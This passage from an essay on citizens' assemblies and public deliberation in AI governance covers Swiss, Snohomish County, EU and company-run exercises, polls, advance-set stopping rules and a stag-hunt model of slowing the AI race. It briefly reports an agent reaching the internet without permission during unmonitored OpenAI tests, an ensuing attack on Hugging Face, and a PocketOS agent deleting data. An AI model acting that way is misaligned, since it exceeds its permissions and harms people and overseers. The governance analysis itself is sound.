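1. Invitation: the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were interested and available for all four days.
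2. Selection by lot: a weighted draw gave volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance. The organisers replaced those who dropped out in the same way until they had 40 members.
3. Evidence: members heard from an AI professor, two members of parliament and a specialist from another organisation, and could question them.
4. Facilitated discussion: trained facilitators led small groups under rules that the members had agreed, such as sharing speaking time fairly. The groups reduced eight sets of issues to five.
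5. Recommendations: members drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed. Organisers edited the text on a large screen so that everyone could check it.

The weighting mattered because only about 2.5% of the people invited were willing to come, and they were not typical. The share with a university-level education was 44% among everyone who answered the questionnaire, 49% among the volunteers and 37.5% in the final group. The draw accounted for characteristics such as age, sex, education and political position, but not opinions about AI. If people who feel strongly about AI are more likely to volunteer, this method will not correct for that.

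A lottery can also miss small groups. If 3% of the population is blind, a random group of 40 has about a 30% chance of including no blind people, unless the organisers reserve a place for one.

The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to check companies' ethical practices, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None specified how dangerous a system must be before someone should stop it. The organisers offered the proposals as a basis for political debate, and no public authority had committed to adopting them.

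### Recent exercises on AI

Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked an assembly of residents how the county government should use AI. The idea came after journalists reported that local officials were using ChatGPT for speeches and emails. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), 29 residents met over three weekends and received $500 each, though New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of residents as 40. Some learned only at the assembly that software called Cora was already helping the county's emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

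Thirty-five recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass. They included telling residents whenever they are dealing with an AI communications system, leaving final decisions to humans, and creating an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. A proposal not to replace whole departments with AI got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it received 23 votes and needed 24.

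The Snohomish County Council had agreed beforehand to officially receive the civic assembly's recommendations and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026. Councillors said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, so they remain free to reject any of the proposals.

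Other exercises have varied widely in size and purpose. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants voted online without debating one another, so this was closer to an open-ended poll than an assembly. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum in which companies asked participants about agents. The newest exercise, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, is a panel on democracy that discussed AI among other subjects.

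| Exercise | People | Question | Method | What became of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a chatbot follow? | Online statements and votes | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles and later added one, on disability rights, to those for its Claude 3 models |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | How should society and politicians respond to AI? | Four days of evidence and discussion | 20 proposals offered for political debate |
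| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How should people use AI agents, and where do they find them valuable? | Deliberation run with Stanford University | Advice to the companies |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 | How should the county use AI? | Three weekends of evidence and discussion | 35 recommendations, to which the council agreed to respond |
| EU panel, autumn 2026 | About 150 from all 27 member states | How can the EU strengthen democratic life? | Three sessions over three months | 23 recommendations, which the Commission says will inform its work |

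California has gone slightly further in promising to use the results. Its Engaged California programme invited residents to comment online about AI and jobs, with live discussions among a smaller group to follow. According to *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026), an executive order of May 2026 directs state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". An agency can still decide that a finding is impracticable.

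These exercises show that randomly chosen people can agree on detailed recommendations about AI. They are much weaker evidence that deliberation changes what governments or developers do. Most of the exercises also dealt with the uses of AI in general rather than when to stop a dangerous system.

### How polls differ from considered judgements

Nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI, according to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026). In one survey Rose cites, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. In the EPFL AI Center's survey before the Swiss assembly, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for Swiss authorities and 57% for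 universities.

A poll measures what people think when asked. In the Swiss survey, 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, and 27% did not know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. Politicians can still learn from the answers that the public wants regulation and distrusts the companies. The answers are much less useful for deciding whether a company should have 30 minutes or two hours to investigate an alert, because few people have thought about that question.

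A considered judgement is one people reach after hearing evidence and one another's reasons. One member in Snohomish had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all. After hearing how other people used it, she came to see its value for services such as translation. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end.

Such changes could come from better understanding, from the choice of speakers, or from something in the news. Comparing the participants with similar people who did not take part helps to rule out the news:

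effect = change among participants − change in the comparison group.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law. The exercise included control groups, which help show how much deliberation changed participants' views. For example, if support for a rule rose from 40% to 58% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, deliberation would account for about 13 of the 18 points. But a control group can't show whether the organisers gave a fair account of the subject.

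An assembly's conclusion also doesn't show what the wider public thinks, because after four days of evidence its members know things that most people don't. A government that follows an assembly's advice may therefore still lose the next election over it.

### Whether deliberation is too slow

HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) reports that Snohomish County's council voted in July 2025 to hold its assembly and received the recommendations a year later. Even some supporters worry about such delays. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says a worldwide, in-person process would be best if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be.

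A report published by the University of Edinburgh calls for a permanent UK assembly on AI, which could save organisers some time because it would already have staff and procedures when a new question arose. Software can also summarise comments from far more people than fit in a room, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests. Letting models simulate the citizens is a poor idea, and contributors to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticise the practice. A simulated resident of Snohomish can't be hurt by a mishandled emergency call and has no authority to speak for the real residents who can.

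DemocracyNext's *AI governance* presents some slowness as an advantage, because pausing to deliberate can make a decision safer and more legitimate. But this works only if the developer waits for the assembly's answer. Otherwise, the system may no longer be in use by the time the assembly finishes its report.

An assembly would still be too slow to respond to an incident. A more promising approach is for the public to set rules in advance, which officials and software then apply as quickly as the incident requires.

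### Rules that the public sets in advance

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies help to set the limits of emergency action beforehand. Officials could then act quickly within them. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft letters about medicines. The public might help to set three rules:

| Kind of rule | What the public decides | How the hospital applies it |
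|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The tool must stop after two confirmed dangerous doses in a week | Software keeps count and suspends the tool automatically |
| Power to stop | The pharmacist on duty may stop it without asking the developer | The pharmacist switches it off at three in the morning |
| Disclosure | The hospital must warn affected patients within a day | Staff use stored records to find and contact them |

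OpenAI chose both the 30-minute limit in its rule for serious alerts and the principle of stopping the job when in doubt. A public assembly could have considered both without knowing how the monitor works. A rule about doubt may also last longer than one about a model's abilities, because it still makes sense as models improve.

Thresholds are harder to write. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Neither number suits every system, since a 5% error rate might be fine for a tool that suggests newsletter headings but intolerable for one that helps emergency operators.

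Specialists also have to turn the number into a test. If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen cases and fails any system with more than 15 errors, a system whose true error rate is 12% will fail about one audit in seven. Checking more cases would make such failures less likely but cost more. The company could avoid failing by persuading the auditor to count only the worst mistakes as errors. Members of the public therefore need to say what they want the threshold to protect, so that they or others can later check whether the test protects it.

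Some decisions will still depend on judgement. A public rule to stop "dangerous" tests would not have changed OpenAI staff's decision on 27 June, because they did not think the test was dangerous. A rule to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission would have been easier to apply, but someone would have had to foresee that case. For cases nobody foresees, the public could adopt a general rule that staff must stop any activity they can't explain, but this would often interrupt harmless work.

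Rules set in advance therefore answer the objection about speed when people can foresee and measure the kind of problem involved. These rules need regular revision. The essay would also have assemblies review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Snohomish's proposed oversight board would do related work more often. One member wanted the board to classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it.

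### Whether the questions are too technical

Some members of the Snohomish assembly arrived unsure what a large language model was, so it is reasonable to doubt that three weekends could prepare them to judge the monitoring of advanced agents. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also argues that assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis takes specialised knowledge and speed, and the details may be dangerous to share. It proposes leaving diagnosis to experts and asking the public about values and acceptable risk.

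That division is sensible, but the two parts can't be fully separated. To choose between 5% and 15%, people have to know what an error does, how often a human catches it and how well the county managed without the software. The experts who explain these facts can influence the choice without lying, for instance by saying that a system is right 95% of the time rather than that it fails one caller in 20.

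Supporters often compare citizens' assemblies to juries, which decide cases involving difficult medical or financial evidence. The comparison suggests that ordinary people can weigh such evidence. But a jury decides one case under a judge's instructions, and usually hears from two sides that try to expose each other's mistakes. Assemblies could also hear from opposing sides by letting a developer and its critics each choose some of the speakers and question those chosen by the other.

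Another way to reduce the technical burden is to ask people to choose between finished options. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people who would study AI for three months and then select three "constitutions", or sets of principles for models, from a pool that others, including AI companies, had drafted. Three months is far more preparation than three weekends. But the drafters would have considerable power, since the council could not choose a rule that none of them had included.

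### Whether elected legislatures are enough

Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad decision about AI, but not a member of a citizens' assembly. A legislature can also weigh the cost of AI oversight against spending on schools and hospitals, while an assembly usually considers one subject. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose.

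This is a good argument against letting assemblies make law, but a much weaker one against having them advise legislators, who still take responsibility for the decision. Nate Nehring, one of the Snohomish councillors behind the assembly, said it would help him to know what the public expected. A facilitator who used to collect residents' views for a nearby city said that retired homeowners often dominated ordinary consultations and young working families were missing. Paying members and providing childcare made the assembly more representative.

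An Irish parliamentary committee on AI included a citizens' assembly among its 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. It repeated the request in June 2026 in a second report, described in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier Irish assembly considered the country's abortion law before parliament put a change to a referendum in 2018, so voters could reject the change.

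But legislatures represent only their own citizens, and AI systems also affect people in other countries. An Italian harmed by an American company's AI agent can't vote for the US Congress. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue for a worldwide assembly, partly to bring missing public voices into the debate. It would include some people national elections leave out, but it would have no power over a developer unless governments gave it some. The fourth premise is therefore most persuasive for risks that cross borders, where it is also hardest to put into practice.

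### Whether organisers can steer or ignore an assembly

Whoever convenes an assembly normally chooses the question, the speakers and the timetable. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes, a member worried about the environmental effects of data centres, complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to its assigned subject. The facilitators said they had to concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. The county executive also kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people who used the systems.

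An assembly's organisers may also benefit from its proposals. The EPFL AI Center convened the Swiss assembly, partly paid for it and supplied its main expert. One of the assembly's proposals calls for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. This doesn't show that anyone steered the members. They rated the organisers as highly neutral, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the earlier survey. But members may not notice that a speaker or an option is missing, so their ratings can't rule out steering.

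Companies have an even clearer interest in the question. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* includes the questions from Meta's second community forum, such as how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences for users". Asking this presupposes that people want such agents. The answers may help Meta design a better product, but nobody can learn from them whether Meta should release it or who should be able to switch it off.

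Governments can also accept an assembly's report and do little with it. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". Parliament later adopted many of them only in weakened form or not at all, and the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Organisers can reduce both problems by making commitments before they know the results. An independent committee could choose the speakers, and the forum's members could be allowed to call their own witnesses and add a question. The government could promise to publish within 90 days which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the rest. A forum run by a company needs these commitments more than one run by a county council, because residents can vote out a council that ignores them.

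### Whether better monitoring or a slower pace would be enough

Many failures of oversight in 2026 raised no difficult questions about values. OpenAI did not need public deliberation to know that it should run its monitors during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. PocketOS needed a backup that its agent couldn't delete. Someone who thinks the gap consists mainly of such mistakes can reasonably want to spend the time and money on engineers rather than on deliberation.

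Public deliberation wouldn't cost much. Payments to the 29 members in Snohomish came to $14,500, not counting staff, speakers and rooms. Better monitoring also raises new questions of value, because recording more of what people do reduces their privacy. Stein and Dunlop, who want much more monitoring, expect that it "will require a broad public debate". Better engineering can reduce the number of harmless conversations a classifier blocks for each dangerous one it catches, but until that number reaches zero, someone has to decide how strict the classifier should be.

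The other alternative, slowing development, would give engineers and legislators more time, but somebody would have to set the pace. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Sorota and Tang, proposed using randomly selected citizens to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help slow the AI race.

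The essay disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two companies, racing against a rival that slowed down was worth 4 and slowing down together was worth 3. Suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2, because the winner might cause a disaster that ruins it too. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does. If it thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, the expected values are

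slowing down: 3*p*; racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The companies need enough confidence in one another to slow down, and the essay argues that evaluators working under the companies' own risk thresholds can't give that confidence to a rival company, let alone a rival government.

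An assembly might be a more credible judge of those thresholds because its members own no shares in the companies. It could not inspect the companies' computers, so it would still depend on evaluators to find out who was keeping to the agreed pace. The proposal also depends on the companies and governments believing that racing ahead alone is worth 2. Any that still think it is worth 4 will want to race even when they are certain everyone else has slowed down.
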